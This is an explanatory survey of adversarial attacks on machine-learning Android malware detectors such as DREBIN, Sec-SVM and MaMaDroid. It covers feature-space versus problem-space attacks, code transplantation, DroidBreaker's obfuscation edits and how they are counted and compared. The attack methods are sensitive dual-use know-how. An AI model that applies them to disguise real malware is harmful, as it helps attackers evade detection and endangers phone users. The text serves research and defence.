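# Realistic and time-consistent evaluation of adversarial Android malware

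## What does an Android malware classifier see, and what is an adversarial app?

Adversarial Android malware is malicious software that an attacker has modified so that a machine-learning detector labels it benign, without changing what the app does. Android is the most widely used mobile operating system, and its users can install apps from third-party stores as well as from Google Play. Antivirus companies were already finding thousands of new malicious samples a day in 2017. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new apps into malware and benign apps (or "goodware"). They also attack these classifiers and report how much of the malware evades detection.

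Most detectors in this literature use static analysis, which examines an app's files without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the app, usually in a virtual environment, and records what it does. Static analysis is fast and needs little computation, but it misses code that the app downloads or decrypts only once it is running.

### What is inside an APK

An Android app is distributed as an APK, which is a zip archive. *Adversarial Patterns* (Bhusal and Rastogi, 2022), a survey of attacks on Android classifiers and defences against them, lists an APK's usual contents: the manifest (AndroidManifest.xml), the compiled code (classes.dex), native libraries, resources such as layouts and images, other assets, and package metadata. Static detectors mostly read the manifest and the compiled code.

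The manifest describes the app to the operating system. It lists the permissions the app requests, such as SEND_SMS for sending text messages, and the hardware it uses, such as the camera or GPS. It also names the app's components: activities (screens), services, content providers (shared data) and broadcast receivers (code that reacts to system events). Intent filters specify which messages a component responds to. Malware often listens for BOOT_COMPLETED, for example, so that it can start as soon as the phone has rebooted.

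The file classes.dex holds the app's bytecode. A detector searches it for API calls, which are calls to functions that the Android system provides, and for strings such as web addresses. For example, getDeviceId() returns an identifier of the phone, and sendTextMessage() sends a text message. Android requires a permission for many of these calls. If the code contains a call whose required permission is missing from the manifest, that is suspicious because the app may be using an exploit to bypass the permission system.

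### From app to vector to score

Many later papers attack or build on the detector DREBIN. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, made it light enough to run on a phone, where analyzing an app took about ten seconds. It collects eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, component names and filtered intents. The other four come from the code: API calls that require a permission, permissions the app both requests and uses, API calls common in malware, and network addresses. A collection of about 129,000 apps produced roughly 545,000 different strings.

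Each string becomes one position in a vector. An app has a 1 in that position if it contains the string and a 0 if it does not, so the vector records presence and ignores number and order. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then gives every position a weight and computes a score:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here xᵢ is the 0 or 1 in position i, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant that shifts the boundary between the classes. The classifier labels an app as malware if its score is zero or more. Absent features add nothing, so the score is b plus the sum of the weights of the features the app contains. The table shows this calculation for five features.

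| Feature | Weight | Malware as found | With two features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS (requested permission) | +0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| android.hardware.telephony (hardware) | +0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| sendTextMessage (restricted API call) | +0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| An activity common in benign apps | −1.10 | 0 | 1 |
| The web address of a popular map service | −0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Score, with b = 0 | | 1.93 (malware) | −0.12 (benign) |

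The three positive weights are averages that Arp and colleagues report for FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The two negative weights and the value of b are made up for this example.

Training sets the SVM's weights by minimising ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one. The sum penalises every training app that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, which widens the margin between the classes, and C sets the balance between the two. With a random third of the apps held back for testing, DREBIN detected 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of the benign apps. A random split ignores the age of the apps, and apps change over the years (concept drift), so the 94% does not predict how well DREBIN would detect later malware.

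### Other detectors

Sec-SVM is a DREBIN classifier with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) shows that the average fall in score per changed feature cannot exceed the largest absolute weight, so tighter limits force an attacker to change more features. If every weight in the table were at a limit of ±0.25, the malware would score 0.75 and the attacker would need four benign features instead of two.

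*MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) uses the order of API calls. It traces the possible sequences of calls through an app's code and replaces each call with the name of its class, its package (java.lang) or its broader family (java). For every pair of names, it then computes the probability that the first is followed by the second. These probabilities are the features, 121 for families and 115,600 for packages. Onwuzurike and colleagues argue that an attacker who inserts useless calls would hardly change the probabilities, but that can hold only where the app already has many calls that follow the same name as the inserted ones.

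APIGraph changes the features that other classifiers receive. *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) groups API calls with equivalent or similar functions, so that a classifier can recognise a malicious app after a new version swaps one call for another. The journal version, *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), extracts knowledge of equivalent calls from API documentation and applies it to five detectors for Android and Windows.

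RAMDA and DRMD are neural-network detectors. Both are among the targets in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of an attack of the same name. RAMDA is also the name of a feature set, which has only 379 API calls, intents and permissions, all of them in DREBIN's feature space. McFadden and colleagues keep 10,000 features for DREBIN itself. DRMD is trained by reinforcement learning. Each decision it makes during training receives a numerical reward, and the network adjusts its weights to get higher rewards.

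### Changing a vector and changing an app

The attack in the table changed two zeros to ones without modifying an app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines terms that separate changing a vector from changing an app. The problem space is the set of real objects, here working Android apps. The feature space is the set of vectors, and the feature mapping φ turns an app z into its vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign. A problem-space attack looks for a modification T of the app itself such that the classifier labels φ(T(z)) benign, and T(z) must be a realistic app that still does its malicious work.

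Feature-space attacks have the longer history. Bhusal and Rastogi trace them to linear spam filters, which researchers fooled by disguising typical spam words or adding harmless words to a message. In 2017 Grosse and colleagues published an early attack on Android classifiers in *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*. Pierazzi and colleagues write that the attack only adds individual features to the manifest, up to a fixed limit. These additions don't change the malware's behaviour, but a defender can remove them before classification, for instance by looking for permissions that the code never uses.

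The hard step is turning x + δ back into an app, which researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. The mapping from apps to vectors discards nearly everything about an app. DREBIN's vector records that sendTextMessage occurs somewhere in the code, but not where the call is, what the message contains or who receives it. Many different apps therefore share one vector, and an attacker can't work out how to build any of them from the vector alone.

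Other vectors correspond to no app. According to Arp and colleagues, a request for SMS permissions implicitly adds android.hardware.telephony to the manifest. A vector with a 1 for SEND_SMS and a 0 for the telephony hardware would then match no app. DREBIN also derives its used-permission features from the requested permissions and the restricted calls, so those features cannot vary independently of them either.

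This problem mostly doesn't arise in attacks on image classifiers. The attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would move the score, and the changed pixels are the new image. An app's code can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, and the mapping from code to zeros and ones has no gradient to follow.

Demontis and colleagues examine how an attacker can change DREBIN's features, and find that adding features is much easier than removing them. An extra permission does not affect what the app already does, and an attacker can put a web address in a method that the app never calls. If the detector analyses only code that the app can reach, the attacker has to alter code that runs. Removing features can break the malware. FakeInstaller, for example, could not send its messages without the SEND_SMS permission. An attacker can hide a web address by encrypting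 it, but the decryption routine may add API calls that raise the detector's score again. Android also checks apps as they run, and closes an app if an edit has left a value of the wrong type in a call.

Even when an attacker only adds to an app, the result may not have the intended feature vector. Inserting the activity from the table also requires inserting the code it depends on, and that code can switch on further features (side-effect features), some of them with positive weights. A successful feature-space attack therefore shows that the classifier's boundary is easy to cross in feature space, but not that any working malware can cross it. However, Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the vector evades the classifier, no permitted change to the app will.

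### What the attacker knows

How an attacker chooses changes depends on their access to the detector, which can be divided into three levels. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model and, in the example, would add exactly the two features with negative weights. With score access, the attacker can submit an app and receive the detector's confidence. Adding the activity alone lowers the score from 1.93 to 0.83, so the attacker learns that the change helped. With label-only access, the attacker receives the label "malware" both before and after that change, so they can't tell whether it helped.

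Attackers who don't know a classifier's weights can estimate them. In one attack simulated by Demontis and colleagues, the attacker knows the feature space and has a separate collection of apps. The attacker estimates each feature's weight as its frequency in malware minus its frequency in benign apps. An attacker who also knows the learning algorithm can train a substitute for the target classifier, called a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues consider white-box access unlikely in practice and use it as an upper limit on the damage. Pierazzi and colleagues assume white-box access because they think a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

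The names for these levels vary between papers. Bhusal and Rastogi call an attack black-box when the attacker does not know the target's architecture, training data or parameters, which covers both score access and label-only access. McFadden and colleagues use "black-box" only for label-only access and call score access "gray-box". Pierazzi and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the target, such as knowledge of its feature set. Anyone comparing two black-box success rates has to check whether each detector returned scores or just labels, because only a score guides the attacker at every step.

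### Counting detections and evasions

The usual measures of a detector use three counts: true positives (TP), malware it flags; false positives (FP), benign apps it flags; and false negatives (FN), malware it misses.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged apps that are malware.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malware that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

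DREBIN's collection has 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps. Across the whole collection, a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1% mean about 5,230 detections and 1,230 false alarms, so precision is about 81% and F1 about 0.87. Accuracy, the share of all apps labeled correctly, would be almost 99%. But accuracy is a poor measure of malware detection, because a program that called every app benign would also reach nearly 96%.

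Accuracy and F1 are hard to interpret when the mix of test apps is unclear, as in a demonstration by Bhusal and Rastogi. They trained a linear SVM on data with 12,000 benign and 550 malicious apps and report an accuracy of 95.04% and an F1 of 89.09%. Changing 12 features then halved the accuracy. If the test apps had the same mix, only 4.4% were malware, so missing every malicious app could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points. The F1 for malware also could not exceed about 64% at the reported accuracy. Either the test set had a different mix, or the figures describe something other than malware detection on the full test set.

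Attack success rate (ASR) avoids the problem by leaving benign apps out. It is the share of attacked malicious apps that the detector labels benign after modification. Researchers normally attack only malware that the detector caught beforehand, because malware it had already missed would count as a successful attack. In the test set of Pierazzi and colleagues, the SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. If they had counted all the malware, the success rate would have been 10% against the SVM and 31% against Sec-SVM before any app was modified, and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, would have looked weaker.

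This way of counting also has drawbacks. The rates for the SVM and Sec-SVM now refer to different sets of apps. McFadden and colleagues therefore attack only malware that all the classifiers under comparison detect, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out malware that any one of them misses. ASR also excludes malware that the detector missed before the attack. If the attacker leaves that malware unchanged, the share of all malware that goes undetected is 1 − recall × (1 − ASR). With Sec-SVM's recall of 69% and an ASR of 50%, about 65% of all malware would go undetected.

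### Where the apps and the labels come from

Many of the apps in these experiments come from AndroZoo, a large collection of apps from different stores. AndroZoo also supplies dates for the apps and summary reports from VirusTotal, a service that passes a file to many antivirus engines and returns their verdicts. Researchers turn the verdicts into labels by setting a threshold on the number of engines that flag an app.

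The threshold differs between studies. Arp and colleagues used ten antivirus scanners, counted an app as malware if at least two flagged it, and removed adware. Pierazzi and colleagues required at least four detections for malware and none for goodware, and discarded everything in between as "grayware". That left about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. Discarding the doubtful cases gives cleaner labels, but it removes apps that a deployed detector would have to classify.

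McFadden and colleagues measured how the choice of threshold affects an attack. Their main dataset holds 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and uses a threshold of two engines. REPLICANT reached a mean ASR of 78.8% on it, and 94.1% on a version with a threshold of four. They explain that malware is easier for classifiers to learn when more engines recognise it. With the higher threshold, the share of unmodified 2022 malware that went undetected fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, so more malware qualified for the attack. The attacker's surrogates also became better stand-ins for the targets.

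## Which conditions make a modified app realistic?

An attack in the problem space has to produce an app that could work and circulate outside a laboratory. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for this: the attacker must be able to make the changes, the app must still behave as before, it must look genuine to a person, and the changes must remain after the defender's routine clean-up. Earlier papers had mentioned these conditions separately, and they collected them so that researchers could compare attacks. Their definitions also cover images, text and PDF files.

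### The four conditions

A transformation T takes an app z and returns a modified app T(z). It can add something, remove something or do both. Obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to analyse, does both. An attacker usually applies several transformations in a row, and T also stands for the whole sequence. The first condition concerns the available transformations, or capability set, written 𝒯:

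T ∈ 𝒯

The attacker may use only modifications that they can make automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues restrict their attack to adding bytecode, because additions leave the malicious code intact. They obtain the bytecode by software transplantation, which copies code and its dependencies from a donor app into another app.

The second condition is preserved semantics: the modified app must behave as the original does. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues use a set of automated tests, Υ, instead:

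⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every test τ in Υ

The expression ⟦z⟧^τ stands for the behaviour of app z during test τ. A typical test gives the original and modified apps the same input and checks that they produce the same output. Two apps are therefore equivalent only for the tests used. If the only test is whether the app installs and starts, modified spyware passes even if it no longer sends data to its operator.

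In the transplantation attack, the inserted code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it should never run. Pierazzi and colleagues also avoid transplanting intent filters, because these could change how the app behaves even if its malicious code stays the same. For example, an inserted filter could register the malware as a PDF reader, and a user who chose it to open a document would start the transplanted activity.

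Plausibility, the third condition, uses a set of tests Π that people normally carry out:

π(T(z)) = 1 for every test π in Π

Each test returns 1 if the app passes and 0 if it fails. An app that passes every test looks ordinary to an analyst who examines it. Researchers in other fields have asked people to judge plausibility. For example, Quiring and colleagues altered source code to imitate another programmer's style, then surveyed developers on whether the result looked handwritten.

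The fourth condition is robustness to preprocessing. Λ is the set of operations, none of them using machine learning, that the defender might apply to an app before classifying it:

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every operation A in Λ

Preprocessing, such as removing code that can never run, must leave the modified app unchanged. This is stricter than evasion requires, because the attacker only needs the classifier to label the app benign after preprocessing. If the original malware already contains dead code, preprocessing will remove it and violate the condition, even when everything the attacker added survives.

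The four sets form the problem-space constraints, Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ}. The notation T(z) ⊨ Γ means that the modified app satisfies all of them.

### The optimisation problem

In the feature space, the attacker looks for the change δ that gives the lowest malware score f, subject to a set of feature-space constraints Ω:

minimise f(x + δ) subject to δ ⊨ Ω

For Android, Ω usually lists which features may change and in which direction, for example only from 0 to 1. The problem-space version searches over modifications of the app, and the four conditions take the place of Ω:

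minimise f(φ(T(z))) over all T ∈ 𝒯

subject to

- ⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every τ in Υ
- π(T(z)) = 1 for every π in Π
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ

The attack succeeds if the score falls below zero, so the attacker doesn't have to find the true minimum. An attacker who wants a safety margin can require a score below −κ, where κ is the desired confidence. For classifiers with more than two classes, f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the attacker's target class.

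The problem-space constraints determine the feature-space constraints. If 𝒯 contains only additions, for instance, the attacker cannot change a feature from 1 to 0. Some problem-space constraints have no equivalent in the feature space. An attacker may want the modified app to be about as large as a typical benign app, but DREBIN's feature vector has no entry for size.

Neither problem limits the number of features that may change, unless the attacker adds such a limit to Ω. Attacks on images usually have one, because a large change would be visible. Grosse and colleagues applied the same idea to Android, allowing at most 20 changed features. Pierazzi and colleagues consider such limits unrealistic for software, because one piece of transplanted code can add many features. In their experiments, evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading the ordinary SVM, but the apps modified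 to evade each detector were similar in size and other statistics. They conclude that counting changed features, as the original evaluation of Sec-SVM did, overestimates the protection Sec-SVM gives.

### Side-effect features

Suppose the attacker has found the best feature-space change, δ*, and now modifies the app to match it. The modified app will often have a different vector:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

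The extra term η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the modified app must still be valid and work. To insert an API call, for example, the attacker must supply valid parameters and import the classes the call depends on. If the inserted code and the malware use the same name for different things, the attacker must rename one of them. Each of these steps can change a feature. The attacker did not choose these features for their weights, so they can raise or lower the score.

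Pierazzi and colleagues compare this with projection in numerical optimisation, where the algorithm moves a point back into the permitted region if a step lands outside it. They draw the vectors that Ω permits as one large region containing two smaller, separate regions, which hold the vectors of apps that satisfy Γ. The feature-space attack searches for the lowest score in the large region and may end at a vector that no app satisfying Γ has. The attacker then has to move to a vector in one of the smaller regions, and η is the distance and direction of that move.

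If δ* gives the lowest score that Ω allows, adding η can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. If the attacker stopped just past the decision boundary, η may move the app further into the benign region or back into the malware region. The analogy with projection in optimisation is limited because that projection usually follows a formula. The attacker has no formula for the set of working, plausible apps, and so needs a search strategy, a method of choosing modifications from the capability set.

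Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, measured how large the side effects of transplantation can be. They repeated the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues on 100 malicious apps, after repairing its software. Against DREBIN, the attack was estimated to change an average of 5.0 features per app, but it changed 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, the estimate was 13.3 and the result was 26.6. The estimates included the side effects of the transplanted code itself, but not those of the additional classes that the transplantation tool imported. All the modified apps still evaded the detectors despite the unexpected features.

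### A worked example

A linear detector might have three features with weights (−0.5, 1, 1) and a bias of −0.6. A malicious app with the feature vector (0, 1, 0) scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the detector flags it. The numbers are illustrative, and the structure of the example follows one by Scano and colleagues.

The attacker can make two modifications. One adds feature 1. The other removes feature 2 but also adds feature 3. For instance, feature 2 could be a web address that the attacker encrypts, and feature 3 an API call in the decryption routine.

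| Change | Vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 | malware |
| Remove feature 2, ignoring the side effect | (0, 0, 0) | −0.6 | benign |
| Remove feature 2, as it happens in the app | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | malware |
| Add feature 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.1 | benign |
| Make both modifications | (1, 0, 1) | −0.1 | benign |

An attacker who looks only at the weights would remove feature 2, expecting the score to drop by 1. In the real app, feature 3 cancels the whole drop. Adding feature 1 lowers the score by only 0.5, but that is enough to evade the detector.

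The example also involves a projection. If Ω lets the attacker change each feature independently, the best vector is (1, 0, 0), with a score of −1.1, but no combination of the two modifications produces it. Making both modifications gives (1, 0, 1), so η is (0, 0, 1) and raises the score to −0.1.

The same modification can have different side effects in different apps. Suppose a second malicious app already has feature 3, with the vector (0, 1, 1) and a score of 1.4. Encrypting the web address in this app lowers the score to 0.4, because the API call in the decryption routine adds nothing new to the vector.

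Scano and colleagues record the effects of the modifications in a matrix E, with one row for each feature and one column for each modification. An entry is +1 if the modification adds the feature, −1 if it removes the feature and 0 if it does neither.

| | Add feature 1 | Remove feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | +1 |

Multiplying each column by the weights and adding up gives the change in score for each modification:

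wᵀE = (−0.5, −1 + 1) = (−0.5, 0)

The attacker can now see that only the first modification helps. If two modifications add the same feature, their columns add up to 2 in that feature's row, so Scano and colleagues limit every value in the resulting vector to 0 or 1.

The method depends on knowing E in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues hold that an attacker generally cannot compute the exact side effects beforehand for feature mappings like DREBIN's. Scano and colleagues reply that an attacker can do so for DREBIN by matching the strings that each modification adds or removes against the detector's features. They disagree partly because the modifications differ in size. Scano and colleagues' attack, DroidBreaker, makes small edits such as inserting one web address, whereas transplantation adds whole classes.

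Whether the matrix method can predict side effects also depends on the detector's features. In MaMaDroid, inserting one API call changes the probabilities of all the calls that can follow the same name, by amounts that depend on the app, so a fixed entry of +1 or −1 can't describe the change. Scano and colleagues tested the matrix method on DREBIN and Sec-SVM, but attacked MaMaDroid by submitting modified apps and observing the scores. They showed that an attacker can predict the side effects of small edits on DREBIN's features, but not that side effects are predictable in general.

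### When does an evasive app exist?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about the relation between the problems. According to the first, a successful feature-space attack is a necessary condition for a successful problem-space attack:

If some T with T(z) ⊨ Γ gives f(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ ⊨ Ω gives f(x + δ) < 0.

In the proof, the i-th modification changes the vector by δᵢ, including side effects, so together the modifications change it by δ† = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ. Since Γ is at least as strict as Ω, Ω also permits any change that an app satisfying Γ can produce. Therefore δ† is itself a successful feature-space attack. The theorem means that if researchers can show that no feature-space attack exists for an app, they needn't try to modify it.

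That conclusion depends on choosing Ω correctly. In the previous section's DREBIN example, the malware had a score of 1.93, and the attacker could add features with weights of −1.10 and −0.95. If Ω allows only one added feature, the lowest possible score is 0.83, so no feature-space attack exists. An attacker who ignores the limit can add both features and evade detection. The theorem still holds, but the limit did not follow from Γ, because it excluded a change the attacker could make.

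The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An evasive app exists if a feature-space attack exists and if, in addition, the attacker can realise every permitted change to the vector exactly:

For every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

To prove it, Pierazzi and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each feature without changing the others. The attacker can then build any δ* by changing one feature at a time. The assumption fits images well, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

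Both theorems depend on how Ω relates to F, the set of all changes to the vector that permitted modifications can produce. The first holds when Ω includes everything in F, and the second requires everything in Ω to be in F. If both conditions were met, Ω would contain exactly the changes the attacker can produce.

The second requirement generally fails for Android because researchers define Ω with a separate rule for each feature, but the features of real apps depend on each other. For example, requesting SEND_SMS also adds the telephony hardware feature, and transplanting an activity also adds the code that implements it. In the worked example, removing only feature 2 is in Ω but not in F.

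A detector can be evaded even when this requirement isn't met. The malware in the worked example didn't meet it but still evaded detection through feature 1. An evasive app exists if the attacker can realise just one successful change. Pierazzi and colleagues require all successful changes to be realisable because the attacker may not know in advance which ones are.

They add a corollary that is more useful for Android. If the requirement holds for some of the features, the attacker can search only those and treat the attack as a feature-space problem. Web addresses are a good candidate, since inserting one into the code need not change any other DREBIN feature. Results from Scano and colleagues suggest that such features can be enough. They compared DroidBreaker with a simulated feature-space attack that changes features individually without side effects. Both attacks evaded detection in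 every case, and each changed an average of 1.0 features against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. For those apps, building a real APK did not require the attacker to change more features.

### Are plausibility and robustness to preprocessing necessary?

Scano and colleagues agree that the attacker must be able to make the changes and that the app must behave as before. They do not accept plausibility or robustness to preprocessing as strict requirements, and DroidBreaker enforces neither.

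| Condition | Pierazzi and colleagues | Scano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Adding code from benign apps | Adding or obfuscating single components, if the app can still be rebuilt |
| Preserved semantics | Inserted code that should never run; the app installs and starts | Comparison of error logs and API calls before and after modification |
| Plausibility | Inserted code comes from real apps | Not required |
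| Robustness to preprocessing | Inserted code that static analysis should not recognise as dead | Not required |

#### Plausibility

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a person may inspect the app in many situations, and that an attack which fools only the classifier then fails. They consider a service that modifies large numbers of malicious apps for customers, where a recognisable pattern would expose many apps at once. They avoid obfuscation for the same reason, noting that antivirus companies often classify apps as malicious merely because they are obfuscated. Transplanted code comes from real apps and is complete, unlike an isolated API call whose result the app never uses. They conclude that transplantation guarantees plausibility by construction.

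Pierazzi and colleagues also limited the permissions their attack could add, because early versions added suspiciously many. Each piece of inserted code could add at most one permission, and not one that Android classes as dangerous. They compared the modified apps with benign ones on several statistics, a comparison they describe as qualitative. The vast majority of modified apps fell within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps, but that range is wide enough to include some very unusual ones.

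Scano and colleagues object that evading a classifier and deceiving an analyst are different goals. They cite *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), in which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case where an attacker needs changes to an image to be imperceptible. Visible changes can also leave what the image shows intact. Similarly, an app can look odd to an analyst and still steal data.

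They also object that no one has asked analysts whether transplanted Android apps look genuine. The always-false conditions that guard the inserted code are a form of obfuscation, which Pierazzi and colleagues otherwise treat as suspicious.

The objection about evidence is sound, because Pierazzi and colleagues give reasons to expect plausible apps but have not measured plausibility. Plausibility is defined by what people conclude when they examine an app. The origin of the code and the statistics can't replace that examination, and neither can starting the app on an emulator, since an app can run well and still look strange.

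Whether an attacker needs a modified app to look normal depends on which apps analysts examine. If they examine only the apps that the classifier flags, they never see an app that evades it. If they also check a sample of the apps labelled benign, an odd-looking app could expose the attack. The argument from images does not establish which arrangement is common in malware detection.

#### Robustness to preprocessing

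The original argument for this condition is that a simple filter could undo some attacks, such as adding unused permissions to the manifest, as Grosse and colleagues do. Rosenberg and colleagues attacked Windows detectors by inserting API calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file, and a defender could filter out those calls too. Pierazzi and colleagues add that weak features are usually the first to change when developers improve a detector. An attack that relies on them may therefore soon stop working. The condition also helps defenders identify weak features.

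Scano and colleagues answer that no machine-learning malware detector performs this preprocessing, and cite DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They also consider it harder than it sounds. The Android system calls many parts of an app, and an app can use reflection to call a method whose name appears only at runtime. Code that looks unreachable may therefore run, so a filter that deleted it could remove evidence of malicious behaviour from real malware.

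Results from two research detectors can't show how all detectors behave, especially commercial ones whose workings are secret. Some modifications are also easier to filter out than others. DREBIN already extracts both the permissions that an app requests and those that it uses, so ignoring unused permissions would take little extra analysis, though it would also discard any that the app needs only for code it downloads later. Dead code is harder to find, so the objection is stronger there.

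Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack against one form of preprocessing. For each modified app, they checked that the optimiser of the program-analysis tool Soot had not recognised and removed the inserted code. A defender who knew how the attack builds its always-false conditions might still write a more specific filter.

Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to about 70 commercial antivirus engines through VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the versions modified by DroidBreaker. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, reduced the figure to 22%. DroidBreaker obfuscates names, web addresses and API calls, so many engines evidently do not flag apps for this kind of obfuscation. The result can't show whether the engines filter out unused components, because they might remove what DroidBreaker adds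 and still miss the names, addresses and calls it obfuscates.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original paper's condition of robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts". An artifact is a trace that a modification leaves in the app. The new condition covers defenders who use such traces to recognise modified apps as well as those who remove them, but researchers must also say which traces they looked for.

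#### What the choice means for success rates

Dropping a condition never reduces the attacker's choice of apps. An ideal attacker therefore does at least as well under the first two conditions as under all four. Success rates obtained under different conditions are not directly comparable, because the attackers faced different tasks.

The shorter list of conditions tests a defence more strictly, because a detector that withstands every modification allowed by two conditions also withstands those allowed by four. But estimating how much modified malware would get past a particular company requires knowing which filters the company runs and which apps its analysts inspect. Neither Pierazzi and colleagues nor Scano and colleagues had that information for any commercial detector.

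## How is the malware changed, and how are the changes chosen?

An attack on a malware detector combines a capability set, the modifications the attacker can make, with a search strategy, which picks from that set for a particular app. McFadden and colleagues point out that papers often introduce a new capability set together with a new strategy and test only the combination. Readers then can't tell whether the attack works better because of its strategy or its capability set.

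### Transplanting code

Yang and colleagues brought software transplantation to Android malware in *Malware Detection in Adversarial Settings* (2017), taking code from malware rather than benign apps. Scano and colleagues describe the method as moving components such as API calls and activities between malicious apps, while Pierazzi and colleagues describe it as moving code within a single app. Pierazzi and colleagues add that it broke most of the apps it changed, on average after ten or more modifications. In their own experiments, evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 changed features on average, so they doubt that the earlier method could have evaded it.

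Pierazzi and colleagues took code from benign apps in self-contained pieces called gadgets, each built around one feature that the classifier associates with benign apps. If the feature is an activity, the gadget contains the statement that opens the activity, the statements that prepare the data passed to it, the class that implements it and the other classes that this class refers to. The gadget omits Android's own classes, because every Android phone already has them. They inserted each gadget into the malware behind an always-false condition, as described in the previous section.

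Because gadgets come from existing apps, the attacker needs no fixed list of modifications and can collect new gadgets as benign apps change. The attacker could also transplant malicious code into a benign app, but Pierazzi and colleagues did not try this because it requires a collection of apps in which someone has marked the malicious lines.

Two later attacks also transplant benign code. EvadeDroid, by Bostani and Moonsamy (2024), looks for API calls in the donor apps. AdvDroidZero, from He, Xia and colleagues' *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting* (2023), looks for services, receivers and content providers. It also adds hardware, permission and intent-filter entries to the manifest. All of these attacks also transplant the code surrounding the component the attacker wanted, which adds side-effect features.

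### Editing single components

Other attacks change one component at a time. Scano and colleagues list six that came before DroidBreaker, including Android HIV (2018), which changes permissions, API calls and strings; BagAmmo (2023), which changes only API calls; and HRAT (2021), which rearranges the app's own methods, for example by moving a method's code into the method that calls it. Such edits have few side effects, but each of these three attacks changes only some of the features that detectors use. For example, editing API calls does not change the permissions that DREBIN reads from the manifest.

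DroidBreaker makes small edits to a much wider range of components. ADE (2020) did too, but its edits often broke the app. DroidBreaker can add API calls, strings, permissions, hardware entries and declarations of activities or services. It can also obfuscate existing components by renaming classes, encrypting strings, or hiding API calls behind other methods and reflection.

| Attack | Method | Main components it targets | Side effects |
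|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Transplantation | API calls, activities and similar components | High |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Transplantation | Activities, receivers, providers, API calls, permissions, web addresses | High |
| EvadeDroid | Transplantation | API calls | High |
| AdvDroidZero | Transplantation and manifest entries | Services, receivers, providers, permissions, hardware, intent filters | Medium |
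| Android HIV | Small edits | Permissions, API calls, strings | Low |
| HRAT | Small edits | The app's own methods | Low |
| BagAmmo | Small edits | API calls | Low |
| DroidBreaker | Small edits and obfuscation | All of the component types that DREBIN reads | Low |

The ratings in the last column are qualitative judgements by Scano and colleagues, who developed one of the attacks in the table.

Obfuscation can change a feature from 1 to 0, which adding benign code can't do. In DREBIN, this works only if the attacker hides every occurrence of the feature. A web address that appears in four places still counts as present if the attacker encrypts only three of them. In the white-box attack, DroidBreaker treats the required edits as one modification if there are at most five, and otherwise leaves the feature unchanged.

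Whether an attack adds features or hides them matters for a defence that Incer and colleagues proposed for Windows malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). A monotonic classifier has no negative weights or equivalent, so adding a feature can never lower the malware score. Transplanting benign code into malware therefore cannot evade the classifier, whichever gadgets the attacker chooses, but hiding a feature still can. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the defence requires manual feature selection, causes many false positives and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13%.

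### How much of the app changes

In Scano and colleagues' white-box test, DroidBreaker modified an average of 8.6 components per app, while the repaired 2020 attack, which uses transplantation, modified 913.5. DroidBreaker increased app size by 0.17%, and transplantation increased it by about 24%, or roughly 1 MB.

Transplantation adds far more components than it changes features, and it changed fewer than 30 features on average. Both classifiers used only 10,000 selected features, and most of the added components matched none of these, so they didn't directly affect the score. They do make the app larger and, Scano and colleagues argue, more likely to break.

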